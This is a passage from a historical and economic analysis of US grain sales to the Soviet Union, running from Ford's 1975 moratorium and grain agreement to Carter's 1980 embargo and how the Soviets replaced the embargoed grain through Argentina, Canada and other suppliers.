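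Ford's advisers estimated what further sales would cost consumers. Seidman's *Economic and Energy Meeting* (1975), a briefing that Ford's economic assistant gave him on 8 September, includes three USDA forecasts:

| American grain sold to the Soviet Union | Forecast rise in food prices, June 1975 to June 1976 |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 5.0–5.5% |
| 10 million tons | 6.5–7.0% |
| 16 million tons | 8.0–8.5% |

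By these figures, another 6 million tons would add about 1.5 percentage points to the rise in food prices, and much less to the overall cost of living. The summary for Ford put the effect on food prices at 3 points, apparently by comparing USDA's forecast for the larger sale with a lower forecast from the Council of Economic Advisers for the sales already made. The corn crop was also uncertain. Over the previous six years, USDA's September estimates had missed the final harvest by an average of 6.7 percent. An overestimate of that size would mean 10 million tons less corn than expected, enough to prevent any rebuilding of stocks.

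Wheat growers thought this was no reason to stop selling wheat, because farmers had already harvested 80 percent of that crop. Ford's options ranged from resuming sales up to a fixed limit to selling the Soviet Union nothing more until the next crop. He extended the moratorium to mid-October and sent a delegation to Moscow to seek a long-term agreement. According to Lipovsky and colleagues, he acted under the president's constitutional power to conduct foreign relations, without invoking the export law.

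The decision also ended the boycott. George Meany, head of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, had urged Ford to do something about the swings in Soviet buying. He and other union leaders were prepared to tell their members to load the grain if the government published its plan. Ford published it on 9 September, and the dockworkers went back to work. The plan included a commitment to carry at least a third of the grain in American ships, whose high freight rates Soviet officials resented.

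Soviet buyers had meanwhile been buying grain elsewhere. A tally in a file at the Ford Library (1975) lists their purchases up to 23 August as 10.3 million tons from the United States, 3.8 million from Canada, 1.3 million from Western Europe, 1 million from Australia and 0.2 million from Argentina. In late September the CIA reported that they had bought almost 3 million tons more in a few days, in small lots from Canada, Argentina, Brazil, Spain and the European Community. This brought the total to more than 20 million tons.

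The Soviet Union also exported less grain to Eastern Europe, whose governments then bought more in the West. Seidman warned Ford on 26 September that other buyers might be ordering American grain for the Soviet Union. The State Department had already asked for a pause in sales to Poland, after Polish buyers had taken 1.9 million tons. That pause ended in November with a separate agreement for about 2.5 million tons a year. The moratorium on sales to the Soviet Union lasted ten weeks, and Soviet buyers found ways around it even though other exporters had little grain to spare.

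### The grain agreement

A moratorium could delay a large Soviet order, but it did not address later ones. According to Seidman's briefing, the Soviet Union had caused 85 percent of the fluctuation in world wheat trade since 1960. The United States absorbed much of that fluctuation because it kept its grain trade more open than other large countries did. One option in the briefing was to give a government board the sole right to export grain, as Canada did with wheat. An American board would have been large enough to set world prices, but its size would also have made its mistakes more costly, and farmers were unlikely to accept it.

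The negotiators signed a long-term agreement in Moscow on 20 October 1975, and the moratorium ended that day. The agreement took effect on 1 October 1976 for five years. It divided each year's purchases of wheat and corn into three parts:

| Quantity in each agreement year | Rule |
|---|---|
| First 6 million tons | The Soviet Union had to buy it, about half wheat and half corn |
| Next 2 million tons | The Soviet Union could buy it without consulting Washington |
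| Anything above 8 million tons | The two governments had to consult, and the Secretary of Agriculture had to approve |

If the total American grain supply fell below 225 million tons, the United States could reduce the amount it made available. According to GAO, Soviet negotiators thought this unfair because the Soviet Union had no matching right to buy less after a good harvest. The agreement that replaced this one in 1983 left the clause out. The Soviet Union also promised to spread its purchases evenly over the year, and officials were to meet every six months.

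Under the agreement, Soviet agencies still bought from private companies at the market price at the time of each sale. As its concession, Washington promised in Article II not to use its legal powers to control exports of the wheat and corn that the Soviet Union bought under the agreement.

Time's *Making the Soviets Steady Customers* reported that the deal pleased almost everyone except farmers who wanted no limits on sales. Farmers were selling a record wheat crop and a corn crop of more than 5.7 billion bushels. That month, USDA lowered its estimate of the Soviet harvest again, to 170 million tons.

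### Oil for grain

Kissinger, by then also Secretary of State, wanted to use grain sales for more than keeping prices steady. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975) for 9 September, he suggested letting Brezhnev tell the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, that he had got 5 million more tons because of Helsinki, where Ford and Brezhnev had just signed an accord on European security. The extra grain would have been a reward for cooperation. In Moscow, Charles Robinson, the under secretary of state who led the American delegation, also negotiated over oil.

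Two years earlier, Arab oil producers had embargoed the United States, and the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) had raised prices steeply. American politicians talked of using food as OPEC used oil. On 3 October, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger told Ford to expect an oil deal alongside the grain agreement. The United States would get about 250,000 barrels a day at a discount of roughly 15 percent, though the text would not call it a discount. At about $11 a barrel, that would have saved some $150 million a year, which mattered much less than being able to show that the United States had used its grain to get cheap oil.

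The Federal Energy Administration's *Soviet Oil Negotiations* (1975) is an account of the talks by a lawyer on the delegation, written for the agency's head, Frank Zarb. At meetings on 30 September and 2 October, the Soviet negotiators would not yet conclude an oil agreement and refused to consider a discount. Robinson persuaded them to work on a letter of intent that would commit both governments to negotiate an agreement within 30 days. By the evening of 6 October, the two sides had nearly settled the letter, with a vague clause on price, and were finishing the grain agreement.

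The next day, on instructions from Washington, the Americans asked for a confidential side letter. It would have set the price of Soviet oil at a Black Sea port 15 percent below that of similar Saudi oil and described the discount as partly a transport allowance. Once the Soviet negotiators understood the letter, they rejected it outright.

The Soviet negotiators objected to selling oil at a discount. They said they traded at world prices, and that a discount would damage their relations with other governments that bought or produced oil. They could sell the oil to someone else. They also found the terms unequal, since the Americans offered no discount on grain and wanted an escape clause for themselves. The lawyer acknowledged that skilled negotiators might be pretending to be offended, but he thought they really were.

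He advised Zarb to sign both documents without the discount, and doubted that grain gave the United States as much power as people in Washington believed. The Soviet Union could buy grain from other countries, he wrote, and the United States could sell to the customers those countries no longer supplied. This would cost the Soviet Union something, but the American position was "nowhere comparable to that of OPEC in oil". He still saw value in buying Soviet oil at an ordinary price, because it would reduce American dependence on OPEC. The Soviets had apparently kept supplying oil to Europe during the Arab embargo.

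According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from about 8 October, Kissinger told President Ford that the Soviets "must have the grain" and would yield on oil if the Americans held firm. He also worried that Senator Henry Jackson, who was running for the Democratic presidential nomination, would accuse the administration of giving up the country's agricultural power. Ford agreed to keep grain and oil linked, and Kissinger expected a result within a week.

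That week, somebody leaked the demand for a discount. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975) for 13 October records that Kissinger told Ford the Soviets were "really mad" and recommended signing the grain agreement and the letter of intent. Ford said he could not "hold the farmers off much longer" and that the oil could wait.

In the State Department's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation* from the same few days, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Kissinger that a very bad crop had forced his government to accept American terms on grain, including freight rates it considered unjustified. He said oil was different because leaders of other socialist countries were sending telegrams to ask whether Moscow would give in, and a Communist Party congress was approaching. He added that 15 or 20 percent did not matter to his government financially. Kissinger offered to sign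 the grain agreement that week with only a letter of intent on oil, and asked for some benefit that he could point to later. The governments never concluded an oil agreement.

In return for the grain, the American negotiators won concessions only on the grain trade itself. The Soviet Union accepted a yearly minimum, a one-sided escape clause and expensive American ships. A public discount on oil would have been a concession in front of allies and oil producers, and the Soviet Union could sell the oil elsewhere. The Americans were also short of time. They had stopped grain sales because they feared a shortage, and a record harvest removed that reason. Each further week of delay hurt farmers whose votes Ford would need in 1976.

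### Did the agreement give leverage away?

The 1975 grain agreement weakened American leverage over the first 8 million tons the Soviet Union bought each year. Before the agreement, Ford could stop new Soviet purchases by asking a few companies not to sell. Afterwards, he could not block those 8 million tons without breaking a signed promise, unless the American supply was short. Since the Soviet Union knew it could get this grain whatever else happened between the two governments, Washington could not credibly threaten to withhold it.

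The agreement strengthened the American position on paper by requiring Soviet buyers to get permission to purchase more than 8 million tons in a year. They had needed no such permission in 1972. How much this mattered depended on the Soviet harvest. In the first agreement year, which ended in September 1977, the Soviet Union bought 5.9 million tons of American wheat and corn by GAO's count, so it did not need permission. It bought 13.9 million tons the next year and 13.6 million the year after, and the United States allowed the sales even though they exceeded the ceiling by more than 5 million tons each year.

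It was less clear how much withholding the extra grain would have hurt the Soviet Union. Seidman's staff had tried to estimate this for his 1975 briefing, when the Soviet crop was 41 to 46 million tons short of plan. They thought the Soviet Union could manage without about 10 million tons by not building up reserves, and without another 10 million by lowering the quality of bread and meat. That left 21 to 25 million tons that it badly wanted to import. It had already bought 17 million, so it urgently wanted another 4 to 9 million. They expected it to do without the rest if the United States raised the price much or demanded political concessions. On that estimate, the United States had leverage over a few million tons in a very bad year, provided that other exporters could not supply them.

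GAO later described the grain agreements as essentially voluntary and unenforceable, and was unsure how far they had influenced Soviet purchases. The Soviet Union bought the required minimum in the first three years, when it wanted the grain anyway. But the American aim in 1975 had been to keep sudden purchases from disrupting the market, and GAO found that these sudden purchases stopped. The American share of Soviet grain imports also rose, from 45 percent in calendar year 1975 to 69 percent in 1979. This left the Soviet Union more exposed to a cut-off and American farmers more dependent on Soviet orders.

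In October 1979, after another poor harvest, the Soviet government asked to buy more than the agreement guaranteed. American stocks were large, so officials had little reason to fear for food prices. They permitted sales of up to 25 million tons of wheat and corn in the year to September 1980, almost twice what the Soviet Union had bought the year before. The agreement protected only 8 million tons of this, and the other 17 million depended on the American government's permission.

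## Why did Carter embargo grain in January 1980, and what did he ban?

Carter embargoed grain because he wanted a response to the invasion of Afghanistan that Soviet leaders would take seriously, and the other measures his advisers proposed looked weak without an embargo. He was leaning towards one by the afternoon of 2 January 1980 and announced it two days later. The embargo stopped sales of American wheat and corn above the 8 million tons a year that the grain agreement protected. It also stopped sales of soybeans and other feed.

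Carter had earlier dismissed the idea of limiting grain exports. As a candidate in 1976, according to an American Presidency Project transcript, he said that American wheat reserves and production would have to fall by more than 60 percent before the country needed to limit exports, a drop he called "almost inconceivable". He was talking about shortages at home, which were the reason for the limits of 1973 to 1975.

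### The options

The Soviet army invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979 and had about 40,000 troops there by 2 January. *Presidential Decisions on Pakistan, Afghanistan and India*, by Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, records what the president decided after meetings on 27 and 28 December. The ultimate goal was a Soviet withdrawal, but if that was unattainable, the United States should make the occupation as costly as possible.

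On 31 December the State Department listed several dozen possible responses, including recalling the American ambassador and staying away from the Moscow Olympics. Suspending grain sales was one of eight economic measures on the list. The department noted that the Soviet Union would have trouble feeding its population after a bad harvest, and that farm goods were the largest American export to the country. It also expected a suspension to meet opposition from farmers and damage long-term sales. The full paper is in the National Security Council's records of the *SCC Meeting on Soviet Forces in Afghanistan* (1980).

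The department estimated that the Soviet Union needed to import about 35 million tons that year and could get at most 10 million from countries other than the United States. Even with the 8 million protected tons, it would be 17 million short. The only loophole officials saw was that foreign dealers might sell their own grain to the Soviet Union and then buy American grain to replace it.

The limit of 10 million tons was doubtful. Other countries had sold the Soviet Union almost 12 million tons in 1975–76, when Ford halted American sales for ten weeks, though they sold it less than 5 million in 1978–79. The loophole was also larger than the officials suggested, because any exporter could send grain to the Soviet Union and leave its usual customers to buy American grain. A lawyer on the American delegation had warned of this during the 1975 oil talks.

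Brzezinski did not recommend a grain embargo at this point. In a memo for the 2 January meeting, he asked Carter to announce a package of measures all at once and warned that critics would call some of the options on the list empty. His own package included expelling Soviet intelligence agents, supplying the Afghan rebels, tightening controls on technology and increasing the American military presence near the Persian Gulf.

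### The meeting of 2 January

The National Security Council met at one o'clock that afternoon. Bob Bergland, the Secretary of Agriculture, was not listed as a participant. Grain came up when Ray Marshall, the Secretary of Labor, sent word that the dockworkers were about to stop loading grain for the Soviet Union, as they had in 1975.

Cyrus Vance, the Secretary of State, argued for cutting sales to the 8 million tons that the agreement required. He admitted that this would be costly but thought that the allies would not otherwise restrict their own trade with the Soviet Union. His deputy, Warren Christopher, who had just returned from consulting the allies in Europe, said they had large credit agreements with the Soviet Union coming up for renewal and would probably let them lapse if the United States took similarly strong action.

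Vice President Walter Mondale opposed an embargo. He said grain prices would drop at once, and that buying up the unsold grain would not help much because traders would still count it as supply. He called food "loaded dynamite" politically. He warned that if the government appeared to be following the dockworkers, Republicans would accuse it of hurting farmers to please the unions. He also argued that grain sales served American interests by making the Soviet Union spend hard currency and helping the American balance of payments. As a smaller step, he suggested refusing another 10 million tons that he said the Soviets were negotiating to buy.

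Mondale's point about hard currency was serious because the Soviet government could buy Western machinery with the money it saved on grain. An embargo would hurt only if the Soviet leadership wanted the grain more than the money, which was likely after the poor harvest of 1979. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, answered a different part of the argument, saying that the United States could not ask its allies to do things that hurt them if it would not do things that hurt itself.

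Carter's advisers also disagreed about whether a grain embargo should replace an Olympic boycott or accompany it. Vance thought cutting grain would make a boycott unnecessary. Lloyd Cutler, the White House counsel, thought a boycott without strong economic measures would look trivial. Brown agreed, although he believed the Soviets cared more about the Olympics than about grain. Jody Powell, the press secretary, said the measures agreed so far sounded "mighty iffy". Brown said there would not be much of a package without grain and the Olympics.

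The timing was awkward for Carter, who was running for re-election. The first contest for the presidential nominations was the 21 January caucuses in Iowa, a state that depended on corn. Carter's chief of staff, Hamilton Jordan, wished they could announce the embargo after the caucuses. Carter expected Senator Robert Dole, a Republican from the wheat state of Kansas, to attack him whatever he did.

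At the end of the meeting Carter said he was inclined to go ahead with the embargo, to give the Soviet Union "a signal on their behavior". He wanted broad support and asked for another discussion the next morning. *Results of the NSC Meeting, January 2, 1980* (Brzezinski, 1980) lists 26 decisions, including smaller Soviet fishing quotas and tighter export controls, but no grain embargo. Carter therefore made the decision in the two days before his speech.

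### What nobody had worked out

On 2 January the officials disagreed on how much grain was at stake. Vance spoke of 25 million tons, and later of 25 to 35 million above what the agreement required. Brown mentioned 13 million, and Mondale said the sales included 17 million tons of corn. Brown put the lost export earnings at about $5 billion, but later that month the administration valued the grain it was withholding at $2.3 billion.

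The officials also did not know whether the government would have to buy the grain. Carter sent for Stuart Eizenstat, his domestic policy adviser, who confirmed that the government had promised not to interfere with the 8 million tons but did not know what the government owed on the other sales it had approved. Vance said it owed nothing, but Eizenstat doubted this. Jordan said he would feel more comfortable if Bergland and Marshall explained the details before Carter decided.

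Bergland then had to defend the embargo to farmers. Mondale recalled that he and Bergland had both disliked it, according to AP's 2018 obituary *Former Secretary of Agriculture Bob Bergland dies at 90*. The minutes of the meeting confirm Mondale's dislike, but Bergland was not there.

GAO found that USDA had too little time between the decision and the announcement to analyse the likely effects or plan how to protect farmers. The government had never before tried to shield farmers from an embargo. Carter announced the embargo on a Friday, so USDA had the weekend before the grain markets reopened. It asked the futures exchanges to suspend trading in wheat and corn on Monday and Tuesday.

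### What the embargo was meant to achieve

Carter did not expect the embargo to force a withdrawal. He told the National Security Council he was convinced the United States could not get the Soviets out of Afghanistan. In his memo for the same meeting, Brzezinski made the same point and put punishing Moscow first on his list of goals.

Carter said that Soviet actions over the next ten to twenty years would depend partly on how the United States behaved now, and that he wanted to "make the Soviets see that this was a major mistake". He was not sure the measures agreed that afternoon, which did not yet include grain, would deter an attack on Pakistan or Iran. Vance and Brown thought the measures would not deter an attack but would send a signal. Brown said the response should make Soviet leaders wonder whether the next step was worth it, and should leave the United States with something further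 to threaten.

The embargo was also a signal to the allies. Vance's case for it depended on their reaction, and American farmers' losses helped show them that the United States was making a sacrifice. This was a reason to choose grain even if the Soviet Union could replace much of it.

By February the administration was listing its aims in a different order. Denis Clift, Mondale's foreign policy aide, sent Mondale drafts of letters from Carter to the British, French and West German leaders (*Foreign Policy/National Security Developments*, 1980). In the drafts, Carter wrote that the sanctions should penalize the Soviet Union. He hoped they might hasten a withdrawal, and expected them at least to deter moves into neighbouring countries. The long-term goal, he wrote, was not to punish the Soviets "per se" but to influence their behaviour so that good relations could eventually resume, though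 a page later he wrote that this required punishment.

*The Soviet Grain Embargo* (1981), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, called the objectives "ambiguous from the outset". That criticism is fair on one important point, because when Carter explained the embargo to Congress on 21 January, he did not name anything the Soviet Union could do to end it. A government needs such a condition if it wants to change another government's conduct rather than only punish it, because the other side has to know what it would gain by giving way.

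### The legal order

Ford had stopped new sales in 1975 by asking grain companies not to make them. Carter needed to stop shipments of grain that the companies had already sold, so he used the Export Administration Act of 1979. The Commerce Department's rules took effect on 7 January.

The act required Carter to justify the controls to Congress. His report, *Shipments of Agricultural Commodities to the Soviet Union* (Carter, 1980), cited two grounds, national security and foreign policy. He found that other measures would not work as well. He acknowledged that the Soviet Union might get some of the goods elsewhere, but found that leaving them uncontrolled would still harm American interests. Congress had 30 days to cancel the embargo by resolution and did not. Controls imposed for foreign policy reasons expired after a year unless the government renewed them, which it did in January 1981.

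Carter's national security justification was weaker than his foreign policy one. He wrote that the exports made "a significant contribution to the military potential of the Soviet Union", but he did not explain how American corn helped the Soviet army, and the rest of his forecast was about livestock and meat. His foreign policy argument, that the Soviet Union should not do business as usual while occupying another country, did not depend on any military use of the grain.

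Carter exempted the 8 million tons from the embargo because the United States had promised in 1975 to allow their sale. Blocking them would have meant breaking a signed agreement while accusing the Soviet Union of breaking international rules. The Heritage Foundation thought the exemption undermined the embargo.

The ban covered more than wheat and corn. The Commerce Department first restricted a broad range of farm goods to act quickly, then began removing items that did not matter. Soybeans and soybean products stayed on the list, along with other goods that could feed livestock. If American companies had kept selling soybeans, Soviet farms could have used the protein to produce more meat from the grain they still had. The rules also covered American goods that companies in other countries might re-export to the Soviet Union. Under criteria attached to one of Clift's memos, officials were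 to refuse licences for any farm goods that could replace the banned ones.

### Why the published totals differ

Accounts of the embargo usually say it stopped 17 or 18 million tons. By 4 January Soviet buyers had ordered about 22 million of the 25 million tons of wheat and corn they were allowed to buy, and exporters had loaded or shipped 5.5 million, according to GAO. The total depends on which of these figures a writer starts from and whether soybeans are included.

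| Total (million tons) | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 17 | Wheat and corn the Soviets had permission to buy (25), minus the 8 still allowed |
| 18 | GAO's total for the suspended goods, which includes soybeans and soybean products |
| 14 | Wheat and corn the Soviets had ordered (22), minus the 8 still allowed |
| 14.4 | Contracts for wheat, corn, soybeans and soybean products that the US government took over from exporters |

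The most common figure, 17 million tons, includes about 3 million tons that the Soviet Union had permission to buy but had not yet ordered. The Heritage Foundation therefore overstated the cancellations when it wrote that Carter cancelled contracts for 17 million tons. It also counted soybeans in that total.

GAO also reported that 18 million tons were under contract when Carter announced the embargo. About 16.5 million tons of the wheat and corn on order had not yet shipped, and soybeans and soybean products would bring the total close to 18 million. Exporters could still ship about 2.5 million tons of the wheat and corn under the agreement, so the best measure of the grain sales the embargo broke is about 14 million tons. The best measure of the grain the Soviet Union lost the chance to buy is 17 million tons.

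### From feed to meat

The administration aimed the embargo at the Soviet meat supply. GAO's *Suspension of Grain Sales to Soviet Union* (1981) noted that the administration expected it to substantially affect feed use, livestock numbers and meat consumption.

Carter told Congress that the 1979 Soviet harvest was 48 million tons below plan and that the embargo could remove up to half of the grain the Soviet Union intended to import. Farms would have much less feed and would have to slaughter animals they could not support, so they would "in due course" produce significantly less meat than planned. Carter wrote that this would impress on the Soviet people the consequences of their government's actions.

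According to the same report, officials projected before the embargo that the Soviet Union would use 228 million tons of grain between July 1979 and June 1980. Losing the expected 17 million tons would cut that by about 7 percent. Livestock ate about half of the grain, so if the whole loss fell on them, their ration would shrink by about 15 percent.

Slaughtering livestock early would delay the embargo's effect on meat supplies. The CIA estimated in 1980 that it would offset about half of the potential effect on that year's meat output, leaving a fall of roughly 300,000 tons, or 2 percent. If the Soviet government kept its herds intact instead, output would fall by about 600,000 tons, or 4 percent, but farms could recover faster afterwards. Soviet leaders could therefore choose when consumers felt most of the shortage, and the CIA did not expect a dramatic drop in the first year in either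 case.

Carter also said that his forecast held only "absent substitutes from other sources". He thought the world market had little spare wheat and corn, but conceded that soybeans were much easier to get from other countries.

### The exporters' meeting of 12 January

On 2 January Carter had asked whether other countries were selling grain to the Soviet Union. Vance said that Canada and Australia were, and possibly Argentina. Carter replied that only the United States had corn. This was an exaggeration, since other countries supplied more than a third of the world's coarse grain exports, and Argentina was one of the main sellers.

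The administration invited the other big grain exporters to meet in Washington on Saturday 12 January, five days after the embargo took effect. In a memo to Mondale that day, Clift wrote that the administration hoped for a commitment from Argentina. The State Department believed Argentina would cooperate, but was unwilling to offer it concessions on unrelated matters such as human rights. This ruled out the concession Argentina's military government probably wanted most, since Carter had criticised its treatment of political opponents.

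Canada, Australia and the European Community gave informal assurances at the meeting that they would not replace the grain the United States was withholding. Argentina sent a representative but did not agree to limit its sales. Nine days later Carter told Congress that the consultations had been "fruitful" and that he expected "substantial cooperation" from the other suppliers.

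## How did the Soviet Union replace the embargoed grain?

The Soviet Union replaced American grain mostly by buying grain that other exporters would otherwise have sold elsewhere. Those exporters' usual customers then bought American grain instead. In the first six months of the embargo, Soviet buyers replaced about half of the grain they had lost. In the next marketing year, from July 1980 to June 1981, they imported a record 34 million tons, only about 8 million of it from the United States. They also replaced all of the embargoed soybeans and bought a record amount of meat abroad.

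### USDA's account of the first year

To measure the embargo's effect, USDA had to estimate how much grain the Soviet Union would have imported without it. In December 1979 it expected imports of 34 million tons for the marketing year ending in June 1980, including about 25 million from the United States. In January 1980 it estimated that the embargo would cut imports of American grain by 11 million tons and that other countries would replace only 2 million tons of that.

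USDA had underestimated how much other countries would sell. According to GAO, USDA estimated by October 1980 that the Soviet Union would have imported 37 million tons without the embargo. The embargo had stopped 12 million tons of American grain, and other countries had replaced 5.7 million. The Soviet Union therefore imported about 31 million tons, more than in any earlier year but about 6 million short of the estimate. The 12 million is smaller than the 17 million that Carter withheld, mainly because the marketing year ended in June, while Soviet buyers had permission to purchase the 17 million tons through September.

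USDA traced the 5.7 million tons to these sources:

- Argentina shipped 2.1 million tons more than USDA had expected.
- Australia, Canada and the European Community together shipped 1.8 million tons more than expected.
- Countries that had not attended the exporters' meeting in January, including Sweden, Thailand, Turkey and some in Eastern Europe, supplied the other 1.8 million.

These figures depend on USDA's estimate of what each country would have sold without the embargo. USDA estimated that Argentina, Australia, Canada and the European Community had intended to ship a total of 9.5 million tons, and they shipped 13.4 million.

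Some officials doubted that the Soviet Union could have imported 37 million tons, because they thought its ports and railways could handle only 32 to 36 million tons a year. If they were right, the embargo reduced imports by only 1 to 5 million tons. But Lipovsky and colleagues give a preliminary figure of 45 million tons for Soviet imports in 1981–82. Unless capacity had grown very quickly, the officials had underestimated it, and USDA's estimate of a 6-million-ton shortfall is better.

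The calendar-year figures that Lipovsky and colleagues compiled show how far the Soviet Union changed suppliers.

| Supplier of grain to the Soviet Union (million tons) | 1979 | 1980 | 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18.4 | 7.3 | 9.5 |
| Canada | 2.9 | 6.7 | 8.6 |
| Argentina | 1.5 | 5.4 | 10.5 |
| Australia | 1.6 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| All others | 2.3 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Total | 26.7 | 27.9 | 38.2 |
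| American share | 69% | 26% | 25% |

The United States sold the Soviet Union 11.1 million tons less grain in 1980 than in 1979, but other suppliers together sold it 12.3 million tons more, so total imports rose slightly. The Soviet Union may still have imported less than it needed, because its poor 1979 harvest had increased its need for foreign grain and it had planned to import much more. The American share of imports stayed at about a quarter in 1981, although Reagan lifted the embargo in April.

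### Argentina

Accounts differ on what Argentina promised in January 1980. USDA officials told GAO that every government at the exporters' meeting, including Argentina's, had informally agreed to cooperate. Lipovsky and colleagues write that Argentina did not agree to limit its sales. The Department of Defense's *Talking Paper For The Secretary Of Defense*, written while the embargo was in force, suggests how both could be partly true. Argentina had a "gentlemen's agreement" with the Soviet grain agency that their direct trade would not grow abnormally, but its government could not expect to control indirect shipments by private firms. USDA officials similarly told GAO that private traders had shipped the extra 2.1 million tons without the government's encouragement.

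The Heritage Foundation saw Argentina as less restrained. The government had already abolished its Grain Board, and according to the foundation it let companies replace as many of the cancelled American orders as they could. The companies sold the Soviet Union nearly all the corn and sorghum Argentina had available for export, and cut their shipments to Italy, Spain, Japan, Chile and Peru. Exportkhleb, the Soviet buying agency, paid them almost 25 cents more than the American price, presumably per bushel, which for corn would be about $10 a ton.

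In January Carter sent Lieutenant General Andrew Goodpaster, a former NATO commander, to Buenos Aires to persuade Argentina to stop selling grain to the Soviet Union. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Argentina*, Goodpaster held long talks with senior Argentines but could not persuade them. In September Edmund Muskie, who had replaced Vance as Secretary of State, met Argentina's foreign minister in New York. According to the record in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's published collection of diplomatic documents, Muskie stressed the importance of "continued Argentine restraint" on grain shipments, but he also raised human rights and the situation in Bolivia as serious problems between the two countries.

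The United States and Argentina had been quarrelling over human rights since well before the embargo, and the Carter administration had criticised Argentina and imposed sanctions on it. Gilbert's *From Condemnation to Conformity* treats Argentina's refusal to support the embargo as the culmination of the hostility this policy caused. Defense officials wrote that the embargo needed Argentina's cooperation, including a ceiling on direct sales and help in controlling indirect ones. They did not expect to get it unless the United States changed its policies on human rights and the spread of nuclear weapons. They also noted that refusing to join the embargo was popular in Argentina.

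A friendlier American policy might have persuaded Argentina to accept a ceiling on direct sales. It seems less likely to have stopped private companies from taking a better price, especially since the government no longer had a grain board. Canada and Australia, which had no comparable quarrel with Washington, also sold the Soviet Union far more grain in 1980 than in 1979.

Argentina's sales grew fastest in the second year of the embargo. In May 1981 *Reagan's grain decision still mystifies*, a newspaper report, put Soviet purchases from Argentina for the 1980–81 crop year at about 9 million tons, and the figures of Lipovsky and colleagues imply about 11 million. By their figures, the Soviet Union took more than three-quarters of the wheat and coarse grain that Argentina exported that year, up from about a tenth in 1978–79. The two governments signed a five-year supply agreement in 1980.

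### Canada, Australia and the European Community

USDA officials told GAO that Canada, Australia and the European Community kept their January promise in the first year, even though they shipped 1.8 million tons more than expected.

The terms of export contracts helped the Soviet Union replace some of the embargoed grain. Most contracts had a loading tolerance, which let the seller deliver 5 or 10 percent more or less than the agreed quantity because it is hard to load a ship with an exact weight. A seller who wanted to help a Soviet buyer could load up to the limit. Exporters had also signed some contracts before the embargo without naming a final destination, and this grain later went to the Soviet Union.

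Loading tolerance can explain only part of the 1.8-million-ton increase. USDA's figures imply that it had expected the three countries to ship about 6.5 million tons, so an extra 10 percent on every contract would have added about 0.65 million. Most of the increase must then have come from the contracts with no named destination. Those sales may have predated the embargo, but they also meant that USDA had underestimated what the Soviet Union would have imported from these countries.

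The promises were also vague. American officials spoke of "normal and historic" sales, but the governments never agreed on a figure. Canada told the United States that it could sell 5 million tons a year without breaking its promise. According to the Heritage Foundation, it had sold that much only once before, in 1972, when the Soviet harvest failed. By October 1980 Canada could sell more grain without interpreting its promise so loosely, because the new marketing year had brought a new harvest. From July to November 1980, the first five months of that marketing year, Canada sold the Soviet Union more than in the whole of the previous one. Its sales for calendar 1980 were 6.7 million tons, more than the 5 million tons it had called normal.

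Canada had a financial reason to sell. Canadian exporting organisations estimated that holding back had cost them 50 to 57 cents a bushel, or $18 to $21 on a ton of wheat. The Heritage Foundation thought the Canadians might have accepted the loss if the United States had enforced the embargo with more determination, but it gave no evidence from Canadian officials. The foundation was arguing for a tighter embargo, and its paper is also the main source for the Canadian complaint.

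Australia had never sold the Soviet Union more than 2 million tons in a year before the embargo. It sold 4.3 million in 1980 and said it planned to keep selling about 4 million a year. In October 1980, according to the *Christian Science Monitor*'s "US embargo hits grain-shy Moscow just the way Carter hoped it would," Australia warned that drought might force it to cut back on grain it had already contracted to sell to the Soviet Union. Its sales fell to 2 million tons in 1981, probably because of the weather. The *Monitor* article also reported that every major supplier except Argentina was refusing to sell more than its historical level, but this was already untrue of Canada or soon would be.

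The European Community sold little grain to the Soviet Union, though its shipments rose from 0.2 million tons in 1978–79 to 0.8 million in 1979–80 and about 1.4 million in 1980–81.

### Where the American grain went

When an Argentine company sent corn to the Soviet Union instead of Spain, the Spanish buyer could order American corn without anyone breaking the embargo. American exports fit this pattern. The Heritage Foundation reports that American grain sales rose sharply in Spain, Italy, Colombia and Japan, all of which had been buying from Argentina. USDA officials told Lipovsky and colleagues that American exporters had gained sales in markets left short of grain when other suppliers shipped to the Soviet Union for higher prices. But rerouting does not explain all of the new sales. Mexico bought more American grain because of a drought, and Japan bought more partly as a gesture of support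 for the United States. China and Brazil also bought more American wheat, and the sources do not show how much of that wheat replaced purchases from other exporters.

Economists disagree about how easily trade can adjust in this way. *Supplier Substitutability by Importers* (Abbott, Paarlberg and Patterson, 1988) compared two models of the 1980 grain trade that used the same data but different assumptions about buyers.

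A spatial equilibrium model of the embargo treats wheat from all countries as interchangeable, so each importer buys from whichever exporter is cheapest after transport. The embargo is modeled as a limit on shipments from the United States to the Soviet Union. Because transport costs differ little between routes, redirecting a few large flows gets around the limit in the model, with little change in the price of American grain or total American exports. An earlier study by Shei and Thompson used this kind of model and concluded that a partial embargo would not stop the target from buying grain at close to the old price.

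Their other model, named after the economist Paul Armington, treats each exporter's grain as a somewhat different product. An importer's purchases from one exporter are

purchases = b × M × (P / p)^σ

where M is the total the importer buys from abroad, p is that exporter's price, P is the average price the importer pays and b is a constant that reflects its existing trade with that exporter. The exponent σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily the importer changes suppliers. If σ is 3 and one exporter's price is 10 percent below the average, the importer buys about 37 percent more from it than it would at the average price. If σ is zero, the price makes no difference. The economists used estimates for wheat that ranged from zero in several Asian markets to 4.7 in part of Western Europe. The range for coarse grains was similar.

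The embargo had larger effects in the Armington model, because importers in that model were slow to change suppliers and could not buy from new countries. Abbott and his co-authors thought that this model described small disturbances better and that the spatial model was useful for understanding how trade adjusts to large ones. They noted that actual trade in 1980 was far from the cheapest possible pattern.

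The embargo had elements of both models. In its first six months, exporters had already committed much of the 1979 crop, and the Soviet Union replaced only half of the American grain. In the second year, exporters had new crops to sell, and Soviet buyers found as much grain as USDA thought their ports could unload. Each model covers a single year with a fixed harvest, so neither includes the extra grain foreign farmers might grow in response to higher prices.

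### Why officials could not stop transshipment

Transshipment means unloading grain in a third country and sending it on to a destination the seller is not allowed to supply. The Commerce Department's rules prohibited exporters from selling grain to another country if they knew it would go on to the Soviet Union. The penalties included fines of up to five times the grain's value and prison terms of up to ten years.

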